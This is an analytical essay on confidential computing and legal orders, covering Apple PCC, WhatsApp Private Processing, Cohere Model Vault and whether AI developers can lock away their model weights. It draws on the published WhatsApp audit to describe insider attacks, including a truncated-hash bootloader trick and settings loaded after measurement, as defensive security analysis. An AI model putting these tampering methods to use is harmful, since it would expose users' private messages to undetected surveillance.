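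Cohere sells AI models to businesses. In September 2026 it added confidential computing to Model Vault, which gives each customer a dedicated installation. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports the company's claim that neither the cloud operator nor Cohere itself can see customers' data. The customer runs a proxy program between its own software and the vault. According to Cohere, the proxy checks the vault's attestation and encrypts each request before it leaves the customer's machine. The proxy checks the attestation evidence itself on AMD hardware but relies on Intel's attestation service on Intel hardware (Cohere, *Remote Attestation*).

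Kerner was unsure whether verification happens once, when the vault starts, or for every request. A Cohere director told him that every answer comes with an attestation report. But that report arrives after the customer has sent the prompt, so only the proxy's earlier check can protect the data.

| Service | Secret that starts with the user | Code the user's software accepts | What outsiders can inspect |
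|---|---|---|---|
| Apple PCC | The request to the AI model | Any version that Apple has signed and logged | All server software, within 90 days of logging, and some source code |
| Signal | Contacts' phone numbers; a recovery secret | The enclave whose hash is in the app | The enclave's source code |
| WhatsApp Private Processing | Messages and drafts | Any current version that Cloudflare has signed for Meta | Server software, for eligible researchers, but not models or system prompts |
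| Cohere Model Vault | Business prompts and answers | A configuration that matches registered reference values | Some verification tools; Cohere plans to publish the serving software |

### What auditors found in WhatsApp's system

Meta hired Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, to test Private Processing before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 problems, eight of high severity. Meta fixed 16 fully and four partly before launch. It did not fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and gave its reasons, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

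Some of the serious flaws would have let someone at Meta run different code without a visible change in the public log. The server loaded some settings after the hardware had measured its software. One possible setting, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load extra code whenever a program starts. An insider could have used it to record every message, and the attestation report would still have looked correct.

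The app also did not check which of Meta's logs a Cloudflare signature came from. An insider could have recorded a malicious server image in a test log that nobody monitored, and the app would have accepted it. Meta has fixed both flaws. While they existed, Meta could have obeyed a secret order without leaving evidence for outside researchers to find.

The auditors also tested whether Meta could single out one person, which matters because a surveillance order usually names someone. The app used to fetch a public encryption key from Meta while the user was logged in. Meta could have given one user a unique key, used it to recognise that user's anonymous requests, and sent them to a compromised server. Fastly now distributes the keys, so everyone should get the same one.

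An insider could still target a user, though less precisely. Meta has roughly 100 network entry points, each serving a region. The insider could send all of one region's requests to a small group of servers, then use timing to guess which request came from the target. Sending the target a message likely to make them use the AI feature at a known moment would help. Meta told the auditors that such attacks would be difficult once the service had many users, and that it planned to change how the app fetches credentials.

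Another high-severity finding was that the app would trust any genuine AMD processor, including one outside Meta's data centres from which a thief had extracted the signing key. Meta now publishes a list of the processors it uses. Hess and colleagues considered this a partial fix, because outsiders can't tell from the list whether anyone has tampered with the processors. Such lists also do little to protect users from the company that owns the machines.

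### Orders for past data and future data

A company that has deleted a user's requests can truthfully answer an order for them by saying it has none. Signal's developer was in a similar position in 2016, before Signal used TEEs, when a federal grand jury in Virginia subpoenaed it for account information. The company could supply only the time the account was created and the date it last connected, because it stored so little data.

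Someone could still have recorded the encrypted traffic on its way to the server. WhatsApp uses temporary keys for each session, so a stolen long-term key wouldn't decrypt old recordings, but the auditors warned that a future quantum computer might. Meta hadn't fixed this problem at the time of the review, but said it was working on quantum-resistant encryption.

An order for future requests is more dangerous, because a company can change its server software or its app before the user sends anything.

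### A compelled change to the server software

If a government ordered Apple to copy one person's PCC requests starting next month, Apple could write a version of the server software that saves requests, sign it, and add its measurement to the public log. Users' devices would find the measurement in the log and accept servers running that software, even if no outsider had examined it.

Apple promises to publish each version within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if a relevant update comes out. The surveillance could therefore run for up to three months before researchers had a copy of the software. If Apple never published it, researchers would see a log entry with no matching software and have good reason to be suspicious.

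Apple would also have trouble limiting the surveillance to one person. PCC removes the user's identity before a request reaches the load balancer, so Apple couldn't simply direct the target's requests to a special server. If it put the new software on a few machines, they would receive a small and fairly random share of everyone's requests. If it put the software on every machine, the program would have to search the contents of each request for a name or some other clue to who sent it.

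Making it impossible to target individual users could also give a company a legal argument. Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 lets agencies require technical help from communications providers but forbids them to demand a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology. The definition excludes weaknesses introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person. A company that can't target one person can argue that an order to weaken its service would require a systemic weakness.

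Publishing the software helps only if researchers can find the change. Reproducible builds would give them the best chance, since anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical copy of the program the company runs. WhatsApp's server images were not reproducible, and Hess and colleagues gave an example of what an engineer could hide in one.

When the server starts, a small program called a bootloader checks the 32-byte hash of the operating system's kernel and start-up files. A malicious engineer could change it to check only the first 4 bytes. The altered bootloader would behave normally in tests, and its new measurement would go into the public log with an otherwise legitimate update. The engineer could then try variations of a malicious start-up file until the first 4 bytes of its hash matched. A computer can quickly search the roughly 4.3 billion possible values of 4 bytes,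 but matching all 32 would be infeasible. The malicious file would give the engineer full control of the server, while the published image would still look almost exactly as it should.

Meta has since automated its builds and now keeps stricter records of where each component comes from. That makes it harder for an engineer to do this alone but wouldn't stop the company from making the change if ordered to. The auditors rated the problem only partly resolved because outsiders could not fully reproduce the images.

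The auditors held the whole system to a standard of "eventual transparency", which allows malicious code to run as long as someone will probably discover it later. The risk of discovery may deter a company that fears for its reputation, but it is less useful against a legal order, because the authority may already have the data it wants by the time anyone notices.

### A compelled change to the app

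The app has access to messages before it encrypts them, so a company could obey an order by changing the app to send a second copy elsewhere, without changing the TEE. The company could also change only which servers the app accepts, adding an unlogged one.

Every end-to-end encrypted messaging app is vulnerable to a compelled app update, whether or not it uses a TEE. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega et al., 2025) sets two conditions for sending encrypted messages to an AI model outside the user's device. No third party may be able to see or use the content without breaking the encryption, and the system may use it only to fulfil that user's requests. A compelled update could violate both conditions even if the servers worked perfectly.

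WhatsApp normally reaches phones through Apple's and Google's app stores. Meta would need a store's help to give one person a different version. Otherwise it would have to ship the surveillance code to everybody and activate it for one account, which would give researchers a chance to find it. The audit excluded attacks that send different versions of the app to different users. Apple wouldn't need another company's help, because it writes and distributes the operating system on its own devices.

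Governments have tried to compel changes of this sort. The 2016 order required Apple to make special software for a single iPhone. In early 2025 the British government reportedly used the Investigatory Powers Act to demand access to encrypted iCloud backups, and Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users in Britain.

Apple's response shows that a company may be able to withdraw a feature from a country instead of secretly weakening it. Knodel and colleagues recall that Apple and Facebook won praise in 2016 for refusing to build weaknesses into their encryption, but worry that companies now have a stronger commercial interest in using private messages for AI features and less reason to defend those messages.

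Meta's account of the threats it faces lists malicious insiders, suppliers and users who attack other users, but it has no category for a government that gives orders to Meta's management. Hess and colleagues come closer to covering this case, since they include "legal authority to demand surveillance or data" among the powers an advanced outside attacker might have.

Cohere's customers are better placed than WhatsApp's users to resist a compelled update. Cohere supplies the proxy, but customers can run it on their own machines, so a careful company can review a new version before installing it, whereas most people let their phones update apps automatically.

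### Whether users can check anything

ANSSI uses the term "confidential services" for services that a cloud provider says it runs inside TEEs. The agency says users can never "meaningfully attest" these services, because the provider fully controls them and shares them between customers. It advises treating such a service with the same caution as its ordinary version.

Apple and Meta can reply that users don't have to check the code themselves, because the device compares measurements automatically and experts examine the published software. Apple provides tools that run a version of the PCC software on a Mac. WhatsApp users can turn on reports that record which servers handled their requests, with the attestation evidence and Cloudflare's signatures. A researcher who finds a surveillance function in a logged version can warn all users.

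This works only if everyone sees the same log. Cloudflare's log for WhatsApp is a series of separately signed entries, and Hess and colleagues pointed out that Cloudflare could show one researcher a different entry from the one it showed another. They suggested linking the entries by calculating each new digest from the previous one:

> new digest = SHA-256(previous digest, new entry)

Two researchers with the same latest digest would then know they had the same history, because changing any earlier entry would alter every digest after it. Meta replied that an attack on the existing log would need two companies to cooperate. That is a reasonable answer if the worry is a dishonest employee at one of them, but it is weaker against the US government, because Meta and Cloudflare are both American companies and could each receive an order. Meta's October 2026 paper still describes a simple log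 kept by a third party, although it says users' reports now include Cloudflare's signatures.

ANSSI's objection is strongest where outsiders can see a hash but not the software behind it. Until Cohere publishes its serving software, a customer can confirm that a vault matches the configuration Cohere registered with Intel, but cannot examine whether that configuration secretly records prompts. (Model Vault does avoid one of ANSSI's complaints, since customers don't share an installation.)

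"Never" seems too strong for PCC and Signal, where outsiders can study what the measured code does. But ordinary users depend on someone competent to study it, and on their device's own software to compare the measurements correctly. There is a good chance that someone will notice a bad change, but users can't stop the company from making it.

### Why this does not protect a company's own secrets

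WhatsApp's servers use the same TEE to hold the user's private messages and the proprietary weights of the AI model that reads them. Meta shows the weights only to reviewers who have signed confidentiality agreements.

Suppose a court orders Meta to produce both the AI's weights and last week's messages to it, which were protected by the same hardware. Meta supplied the weights, so it can copy them from its own storage. It has no copy of the messages, because they came from users' phones and the servers did not keep them.

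A developer could try to protect its model weights by copying PCC's design. It could remove remote login from its servers, publish the hash of every approved program in a log, and use a key service that rejects any program missing from that log. But it couldn't delete the weights after each request, as PCC does with user data, because it needs them for the next one. The encrypted weights and their key would have to be stored somewhere, and the developer would normally control both.

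The public log would also protect the weights less than it protects PCC users' data. If a court order made the developer approve a program that exports the weights, outsiders might see a new hash in the log, but the key service could already have released the key. A PCC user who learns of a suspicious entry can stop sending requests and so keep future secrets from Apple. Nobody outside the developer can withhold the weights, and the developer, which would check the code and refuse to release the key, is itself under the order.

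## Whether an owner can give up its own access in advance

A developer that expects legal trouble could give up its own access before any order arrives. If nobody at the company can approve a program that exports the data, the second step of the argument (that the data owner writes the release policy) is false, and an order to the developer may achieve nothing.

A developer that gives up its own access in advance may produce one of three results, which are easy to confuse. Compliance with an order may become impossible because nobody can produce readable weights without breaking the TEE. The developer may be unable to comply, but an authority can go to somebody else who can. Or the developer may still comply, but a week late or with a public record of what it did.

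In the weights example, the question is whether the developer can lock the release policy at *M* = {a41c}, so that Serve keeps running and Export can never get the key.

### A release policy that nobody can edit

Azure's key service lets an owner mark a key's release policy as immutable, after which it "cannot be changed under any circumstances", according to Microsoft's programming reference *Create Key*. Policies are editable by default, as Microsoft's command guide *az keyvault key* explains. Once the developer has made *M* = {a41c} immutable, an engineer who tries to add Export's hash will fail, no matter who gave the instruction.

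The freeze doesn't cover decryption, because a release policy governs only the export of a key to a TEE. Decryption is a separate operation with its own permission. The key service uses the key on the caller's behalf and returns the result, without requiring an attestation report. Each request decrypts only a small block, far less than a weights file. But developers normally encrypt a large file with a short file key, which fits in one block, and then encrypt that file key with the key in the service. An engineer with permission to decrypt could therefore recover the file key from an office computer, and the frozen policy would not apply. The developer can remove decryption from the key's list of permitted operations, but the command that updates a key can also change that list, and Microsoft mentions no exception for keys with immutable policies.

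Freezing a policy does not fix flaws in its wording. One of Microsoft's sample policies identifies code by its signer, so a developer that froze that policy could still sign Export and get the key.

Other policies depend on claims, which are signed statements that an attestation service makes about a TEE after examining the evidence. A second set of rules determines which claims the service issues, and the party relying on the claims usually writes those rules too. An example in Microsoft's *How to author an attestation policy* assigns a "SecurityLevelValue" of 100 to everything that passes an initial check. If the frozen release policy required only that value, the developer could make Export satisfy the policy by loosening the check.

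It is unclear whether an owner could also run the attestation service. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* rules this out, but its *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* says other services may work if their tokens have the right form and certificates. An owner that ran its own service could sign a false statement that Export was Serve.

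A careful developer would freeze a policy that names one exact program and relies on Microsoft's shared attestation service, and would make sure that nobody could turn decryption back on. The developer could still shut Serve down by disabling the key, but could no longer approve new code.

The authority could then turn to Microsoft, which runs both the attestation service and the key service. If Microsoft signed a false claim about a program the authority chose, the key service would release the key to that program. Whether a government can demand this help is as unsettled as it is for a cloud operator's own hardware. Microsoft's sentence about "any circumstances" also leaves open whether its own engineers could change a frozen policy. Amazon, however, can restore an owner's access to a key, since AWS tells customers who have locked themselves out to ask its support staff to do so.

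### Sealing the weights to one program

Sealing with MRENCLAVE, which ties a file to one exact program, needs no key service or written policy. If Serve sealed the weights this way and no other copy existed, neither Export nor a corrected version of Serve could open them.

The developer would keep whatever powers Serve already gives it. A backup command would let the developer regain access, and so would an unmeasured settings file like the one auditors found in WhatsApp's system. A court could order the developer to use either.

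If Serve has no such function, the authority can only turn to the cloud operator, which has the machine but would have to break the TEE. Breaking it may get easier with time. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) points out that in SGX, the key from which a processor derives its sealing keys is fixed, so a machine that has leaked it stays vulnerable even after the maker repairs the original flaw. The system described in the paper moves encryption keys out of the processor partly for this reason.

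Sealing is also impractical for a business. A sealed file opens on only one processor, so a developer with a hundred servers needs a hundred sealed files and loses one each time a processor fails. To replace lost files, the developer needs a master copy of the weights, and an authority would ask for that copy instead.

### Destroying every copy of the key outside the TEE

The AI company Nous Research and a team from Teleport and Flashbots locked themselves out of a Twitter account as an experiment. They wanted to prove that no human was writing the posts of TEE_HEE, an AI agent. Nous Research's *Setting your pet rock free* describes how they did it:

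1. The builders gave a program in an Intel TDX TEE the password to an e-mail account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options and replaced the password with one it had generated itself.
2. It logged in to Twitter, changed that password too, linked the account to the e-mail address from step 1, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
3. It produced an attestation report containing the account's name. Anyone could compare the measurement in the report with the published source code.

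The builders had considered promising to forget the password instead, but rejected the idea because nobody could verify such a promise. A developer likewise can't prove that it has deleted its weights key. To show that it has no copy, it would have to generate the key inside a TEE with a program that never exports it. It would also have to train the model inside a TEE, since hiding the key achieves nothing if the unencrypted weights are still on a training server.

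Nous Research's lock was temporary. After seven days the program printed the passwords to a log so the builders could recover the account or hand it to another AI. If a court had ordered them to give up the account on the second day, they could have complied on the seventh. They acknowledge that they also kept the power to switch off the machine.

Deleting a key from a cloud key service can be slow as well. According to Microsoft, some Azure vaults keep a deleted key recoverable for 7 to 90 days, and in some of those even a privileged user can't erase it sooner. A developer that deleted its key from such a vault on Monday and received an order on Friday could still recover the key. To give up access, the developer would also have to find and destroy any backups, and the original if it had imported the key.

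If the developer really did destroy every other copy, an authority's only option would be to try to extract the weights from the TEE. But the key would then exist only in the memory of running machines, so a power cut could destroy the model. Sealing the key to disk would avoid this but introduce the difficulties with sealing.

### Giving the decision to an outside party

In November 2015, Microsoft announced two data centres in Germany under the control of T-Systems, a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary that would act as data trustee. Microsoft said it would have no access to customers' data without permission from the customer or the trustee. eWeek's *Microsoft Bringing Cloud Services to Germany Using Data Trustee Model* reported that even when Microsoft had permission, T-Systems would supervise the work under German law. A foreign authority would have had to ask the trustee for the data, as in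 the Data Trust cloud that Schwartz describes.

The trustee controlled access, but Microsoft still wrote the software. Nextcloud's *Microsoft and Telekom no longer offer cloud storage under German jurisdiction* notes that a foreign government could perhaps have compelled Microsoft to add a back door. The developer in the weights example could exploit the same weakness unless the trustee understood the program well enough to refuse it. If the trustee approved hashes but had nobody able to read code, the developer could submit Export as a routine update and the trustee would approve it.

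Dstack, built by Zhou and colleagues at the company Phala Network, spreads the decision among several people and makes it public. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, holds the list of approved hashes. Suppose the developer needs signatures from three of five signers, and three of the five are outside auditors. To get Export approved, the developer would publish the code and submit its hash, 9e07, to the contract. Each signature would be recorded publicly. The key service would accept Export only after the third signature, so at least one auditor would have to agree.

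The developer can still propose code but can no longer approve it alone. An authority could order the developer to submit Export and then order the auditors to sign, if it had jurisdiction over enough of them. If all five signers worked for the developer, one order would be enough. If the developer's contract with the auditors gave it a right to instruct them, the weights would probably remain within its control in the legal sense. A right to replace them would invite comparison with Lawrence, who lost because he could appoint his own trustees.

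Outside approval is slow and expensive. The auditors would have to review every update to Serve, including urgent fixes, and they might go out of business. Microsoft closed its German trustee cloud in October 2021. Microsoft's *Welcome to Azure Germany* cites changes in customers' needs and promotes replacement data centres with competitive prices and a full connection to its global cloud. Nextcloud, which sells a rival product, says the newspaper *Handelsblatt* called the trustee cloud "over-priced, under-performing and unpopular with customers" and reported that Microsoft lost more than €100 million. Even allowing for the rivalry, too few customers seem to have been willing to pay for a trustee.

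The table assumes that the developer has closed the gaps described above and has no other copy of the weights.

| Arrangement | What the developer can still do | Who can receive the order instead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immutable release policy | Disable or delete the key | The company that runs the key service and attestation service | Displaced |
| Sealing to one program | Stop the program; use its existing functions | The cloud operator, for help in breaking the TEE | Impossible while the TEE holds |
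| No key outside the TEE | Stop the machine | The cloud operator, for the same help | Impossible while the TEE holds; only slow if there is a timed release |
| Outside approval | Propose a program | The approvers | Displaced; also visible if approvals are public |

### Copies made before the lock

Most developers could not meet the assumption in the table. Training usually produces a model's weights in readable form, and developers usually save them at intervals in case the run fails. Staff may copy them again for testing. A developer can comply with an order using one forgotten copy on a backup disk, however strict the policy on the production servers.

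A lock also applies only to what the developer locked. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), a paper about an autonomous agent on the Solana blockchain, reports that on August 2, 2026, the agent's operator permanently gave up the right to change the agent's programs, and that anyone can check this on the blockchain. It adds that a new deployment would be changeable until its operator did the same. Similarly, a developer with a readable copy of its weights could encrypt that copy under a second key with a looser policy. The public could confirm that the first key was frozen without learning anything about the second.

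A developer could avoid making readable copies by training inside a TEE from the start, and a rich company could bear the loss of training speed that Asad and Grunseid measured. The larger obstacle is that researchers keep writing new programs to run on the model, such as one to test whether it gives dangerous answers, another to find out why, and another to train the fault away. Each program has a new hash that a frozen policy would reject. If the policy accepted whatever the research team wrote, it would accept Export too. A developer can therefore lock a finished model much more easily than one it is still improving, and even a finished model may later need repair.

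A company that has locked away its only copy of a model may still be able to train the model again. An ordinary request for documents would be a weak basis for ordering it to retrain, since such requests cover things that already exist. But the developer probably still has the training data and code in readable form for its next model. An authority with enough computing power could demand those and do the training itself, or a statute could require the developer to do it. Retraining would be expensive, and the new weights would differ from the old ones because training involves chance. The difference might not matter to a government that wants a capable model, but it would matter to a court trying to learn why the original model harmed somebody.

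### Flaws found after the lock

*TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the history of attacks on TEEs as "an endless arms race" and concludes that a service meant to run for months or years must be able to remove compromised machines, admit repaired ones and refresh its secrets. Each of these tasks requires a person or an agreed procedure with the power to change what the service accepts.

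A developer that freezes its policy can no longer raise *v*, the minimum firmware version. Suppose it froze the policy with *v* = 10, and researchers later find a flaw in version 12 that lets a cloud operator read a TEE's memory. The chip maker fixes the flaw in version 13, but machines running version 12 will still get the key. An operator that wanted the weights could put off the update. Freezing the policy makes the developer less able to obey an order, but it also gives up some of the protection against the operator that the developer used a TEE to get.

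Freezing an exact version number has the opposite effect, because a policy that named version 12 would refuse the key to every machine that had installed the repair. Azure's policy language at first allowed only exact matches, according to Microsoft. The developer could instead require Microsoft's attestation service to classify the machine as compliant, as some of the Azure samples do. Microsoft could then tighten its standard when a flaw became public, without any change to the developer's policy, but this gives Microsoft more influence over who gets the key.

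Flaws in Serve are just as hard to fix. A frozen policy excludes the repaired program, so the developer must either keep running the faulty one or disable the key and lose the service. The developer could have built a function into the original Serve that hands the weights to an approved successor, but whoever approves the successor can receive an order. On Secret Network, the validators were the approvers.

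*Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement* (2026), a paper on blockchain ledgers, accepts this drawback in its strictest design. If an unchangeable contract has a bug, its operators have to set up a new one, and users who can't withdraw from the old one through its normal exits are stranded there. For the contract's adjustable settings, the paper proposes that at least five of nine signers approve a change, which then waits at least seven days and applies only to future entries. A developer could similarly keep a strict rule for each finished model and change the rules only for later ones, but it couldn't correct flaws in the old rule.

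Repairs also cannot undo a past theft. Xu and colleagues note that attestation cannot protect secrets that a compromised TEE has exposed. Dstack can replace its root key, with a handover period in which applications re-encrypt their data, but anyone who has already copied the weights no longer needs the key.

### Why an owner might do it anyway

A lock can discourage people from applying pressure. A criminal who threatens an engineer gains nothing if the engineer can't export the weights, and a government may not bother with an order that it expects to fail. This works only if outsiders believe the lock is real, so the attestation report in Nous Research's experiment is more useful than a promise. SCRT Labs could have used something similar for Secret Network.

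A waiting period gives the owner time to go to court. A seven-day delay like the one proposed for blockchain settings adds little in an ordinary US lawsuit, where the owner already has weeks to object. It would help much more against an urgent or secret demand, since the owner could ask a judge to suspend the order before the change took effect. An authority might respond by ordering the owner to start the waiting period immediately and contest the order afterwards.

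A public record is easier for an owner to accept than either of these, because the owner gives nothing up. Zhou and colleagues intend their record of approvals to let users check every change to an application. For model weights, such a record would mainly provide evidence after the fact, unless the system also delayed approved changes.

### What the owner risks

The most obvious risk is losing the asset. In February 2026 a customer asked on Microsoft Q&A (2026) how to undo an immutability lock on some Azure backups after realising that the retention settings were wrong. The answer was that even Microsoft's support staff could not remove such a lock. The customer could still lengthen the retention period and probably faced a larger storage bill, but a developer that made a comparable mistake with its weights key could lose the model. Even Nous Research, which had a strong incentive to make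 its lock look absolute, built in a way to recover the account after a week.

The developer may also worsen its legal position, because courts may not excuse an inability that it brought on itself, as Lawrence's case suggests. Timing would probably matter a lot. A developer could give an honest business reason for locking its production servers on a security consultant's advice years before any dispute, but it would struggle to give one for freezing its policy a week after a regulator's first letter.

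Whether a company should be able to give up access to its own records in advance is a separate question. In *Wilson*, the U.S. Supreme Court based a corporation's duty to produce its books partly on the state's power to inspect the companies it creates. A company that could put its records permanently out of reach would escape that power by its own choice, whether the authority was persecuting it or investigating a death.

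A developer that can't approve new code also can't retrain the locked weights or repair Serve. If a court found that the model reveals private medical records and ordered the developer to remove them, the developer could obey only by disabling the key, which would shut the model down.

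## What this means for AI developers and their model weights

Most developers will keep the power to approve new code, because they need it to repair and improve their models. A court with authority over such a developer can get the weights by ordering it to approve code that releases them, whatever hardware they run on. Confidential computing still limits what a government can get from anyone else, so its value to a developer depends on who operates the machines and which governments can give that operator orders.

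### Where the weights run

A developer can run its model in its own data centre, rent machines from a cloud operator, or send the encrypted weights to machines that belong to a customer or a company abroad. The table shows whether confidential computing obstructs an order for readable weights in each case, assuming that the developer runs its own key service and can edit the release policy. The host is whoever runs the machines. In the last row, the order comes from the host's government.

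| Where the weights run | Order to the developer | Order to the host | Order to the chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own data centre | Not obstructed: the developer can approve a program that exports the weights | Not obstructed: the host is the developer | Nothing to obstruct: the chip maker has no copy of the weights |
| A rented cloud in the developer's country | Not obstructed: the developer can still approve an export | Obstructed if the order is for data, because the operator has only ciphertext; weakly obstructed if the operator must help break the TEE | The chip maker has no copy, but it could forge reports or sign firmware that helps defeat the TEE |
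| A customer's machines in the developer's country | Not obstructed: the developer can still approve an export | Obstructed as in a rented cloud, though the customer could run the model for the authority | The chip maker could help defeat the TEE, as in a rented cloud |
| A host abroad whose government has no power over the developer | The TEE is no obstacle, but that government cannot enforce the order | Obstructed as in a rented cloud, and the government cannot turn to the developer instead | The chip maker could help defeat the TEE, if that government can reach it |

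A developer can use TEEs in its own data centre to protect the weights from a dishonest technician or an intruder who has taken over the operating system. TEEs don't protect the weights from a legal order, because the company that runs the machines also writes the release policy.

When a developer rents machines, the authority has a second company to approach. On ordinary servers, the cloud operator could supply readable weights, perhaps without the developer's knowledge. A working TEE prevents this. At best, confidential computing therefore puts a developer that rents machines in the same legal position as one that owns them, because the authority has to ask the developer for readable weights in either case.

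A customer that runs the model on its own premises is in much the same position as a cloud operator, but the developer has more reason to worry about the customer. A large cloud company has a reputation to protect and guards at its sites, while a customer may have neither and may want the weights for itself.

### A host under a foreign government

Suppose an American developer serves its model from a data centre in another country, and that country's government wants the weights. The developer can ignore the local courts because it has no staff or property there, but the data centre's operator can't, because its staff live there and the police can enter the building.

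With a TEE, the host could hand over the encrypted weights and its logs, but the developer would refuse to supply the key. The government would then have to order the host to attack the TEE. The memory-bus attacks of 2025 suggest that a state could do this, but it would need skilled people and a running machine that still held the decrypted weights.

Confidential computing matters most when a developer's weights are hosted in a foreign country. If the developer's own government gets only ciphertext from the host, it can order the developer to hand over the weights instead. A foreign government doesn't have that option, so whether it gets the weights depends on whether it can break the TEE. This is also a very difficult attack for a TEE to withstand, because the attacker is a state that controls the building and can take its time.

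The chip maker's location matters too. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, so when an American developer uses a host abroad, the host's government can't easily order the chip maker to forge an attestation report. But a TEE gives a European developer that rents from an American cloud little protection against the US government, which can compel both the cloud operator and the chip maker even if it has no power over the developer.

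A developer that sells its model in a country probably has employees, a subsidiary or money owed by customers there, and the government could threaten any of these until the developer handed over the weights. The developer could comply as easily as it could with a court order at home. Keeping everyone who can approve code outside the country would make local staff less useful to threaten, but the company would still have money at stake.

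A developer that learns of the threat can change its release policy so that the host's machines get no more keys, but a machine that already has the weights in memory would keep them. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) suggests research into remote "kill switches" that isolate a data centre or wipe its data after a suspected compromise. A hostile host could block the signal, because it controls the network. A program that erases the weights unless it receives a message from the developer every hour might work better, although a network fault could then take the service down.

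Confidential computing does not stop a developer's own government from demanding its model weights. A US court can order an American company to produce data it controls, even if the data is stored on a server abroad. Hosting a model in a second country therefore gives that country's government a chance to obtain the weights, in addition to the developer's own.

OpenAI addresses foreign hosting in a security statement for OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with other governments. The company promises that no individual or entity will gain access to its models, intellectual property or information systems "without our direct approval". A TEE could help OpenAI prevent a host abroad from gaining access without that approval. But OpenAI could still give its approval, and a US court could order it to do so.

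The same statement acknowledges that some advanced models may be too risky to deploy in certain environments, and says that OpenAI will assess each new model before deploying it. This assessment is probably the more important safeguard. If a foreign state would go to great lengths to get a model, the developer can protect it better by keeping the weights out of that country than by relying on a TEE there.

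### Weights on a customer's machines

Some customers insist on running AI models on machines they control, including "sovereign" clouds that stay within their country's borders. A developer can limit by contract how the customer uses the weights, but it has no technical way to enforce those limits once the weights have left its servers.

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard for this problem in September 2026, called the Weight Custody Manifest. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, Pogorelec (2026) quotes an OPAQUE executive as saying that the standard "protects the model from the customer". The model's builder signs a set of conditions for decrypting the weights. A key broker, which acts as the key service in the weights example, checks the customer's machine against those conditions and encrypts the key for the attested program. The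 builder can withdraw access later if the conditions change.

OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration, however, runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary process, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key, so its 91 tests can confirm the protocol's logic but not the security of any machine. Pogorelec also notes that the broker can't tell a legitimate signing key from one that an attacker has extracted from the hardware. This limitation is serious when the customer is the suspected attacker, because the customer has the hardware.

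If a government orders the customer to hand over readable weights, the customer can answer that it has no key. The builder could comply with such an order much more easily by signing new conditions that fit a server the authority chooses. The broker would then send the key to that server.

NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture, a set of designs for companies that want to build such systems, makes a similar division of powers. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* has a table that lists what each party controls and what the others should not trust it with. These are the four most relevant parties:

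| Party | Controls | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider (the developer) | The weights, the program that runs them, the approved measurements and the key policy | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and logs |
| Enterprise data owner (the customer) | Who may use the model, what data goes in and how long to keep it | Readable weights, their keys or the model's internals |
| Platform operator (the host) | The machines, network, storage and monitoring | Readable weights, their keys or decrypted memory |
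| Key-release authority | The verifier's settings and the key service | Administration of the host, by default |

The restrictions on the model provider all protect the customer, and none of them stops the provider from accessing its own weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, in its version for confidential virtual machines, places every party, including the model provider, outside the boundary of the environment where the model runs. But the provider chooses the software inside that boundary, so it can choose software that exports the weights.

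In NVIDIA's design, the model owner defines the approved measurements and release conditions, and the key-release authority only applies them. Even if a developer appoints a separate company as the authority, that company cannot serve as an independent check by refusing keys to a program that exports the weights once the owner has approved it.

NVIDIA acknowledges that its design does not protect against side channels, physical attacks, flaws in the program that runs the model, or a compromised administrator at the key-release authority. The exclusion of physical attacks matters most on a customer's premises, where the customer can open the machine. NVIDIA does claim protection against people who use ordinary administrative tools. That probably covers most customers, since few would try to tap a memory bus.

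### The attackers that developers have in mind

AI developers and security researchers who have published their reasons for protecting model weights worry mainly about theft. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) describe security measures to stop "bad actors" from stealing a model with dangerous capabilities. They want fewer people to be able to access the weights on their own, so researchers would work through interfaces that the company can secure. This would make it harder to recruit one employee as a spy, but it would have little effect on an order to the company, which can instruct all its employees to comply.

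OpenAI's 2024 post explains that model weights are harder to guard than other valuable files because they are useful mainly while they are online and answering requests, whereas an important signing key can be kept offline in a vault. OpenAI wants to encrypt weights so that only GPUs belonging to authorized parties can decrypt them. It is especially concerned about hackers, unauthorized cloud engineers and data-centre technicians, and anyone who corrupts those workers or steals their credentials.

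*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, covers a much wider range of attackers. It describes 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover, and sets five security levels, one for each grade of attacker. The strongest attacker is a state that can spend heavily on a single operation.

| Source | Who should not get the weights | What the developer keeps or does |
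|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | "Bad actors" who might steal a dangerous model | Works on the weights through secured interfaces |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Hackers, cloud engineers, technicians and anyone who corrupts them | Has weights that only authorized parties' GPUs can decrypt |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | The host, the user and anyone who controls the machines outside the TEE | Sets the policy for releasing the key |
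| RAND | Five grades of attacker, up to well-funded foreign states | Raises its security level to match the attacker |
| *AI Security Priorities* | Sophisticated thieves, insiders and compromised suppliers | Keeps "control over proprietary weights" |
| NVIDIA | The customer and anyone with privileged access to the platform | Defines the approved software |
| Weight Custody Manifest | The customer | Signs the conditions and can withdraw access |

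The threat models from OpenAI, NVIDIA, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not include a lawful demand on the developer itself. Neither does the chapter on confidential computing in *AI Security Priorities*. That omission is reasonable when planning against theft, since obeying a valid order isn't theft. But a reader who learns that a design could resist "nation-states" may assume, without support from these designs, that it also resists the developer's own government.

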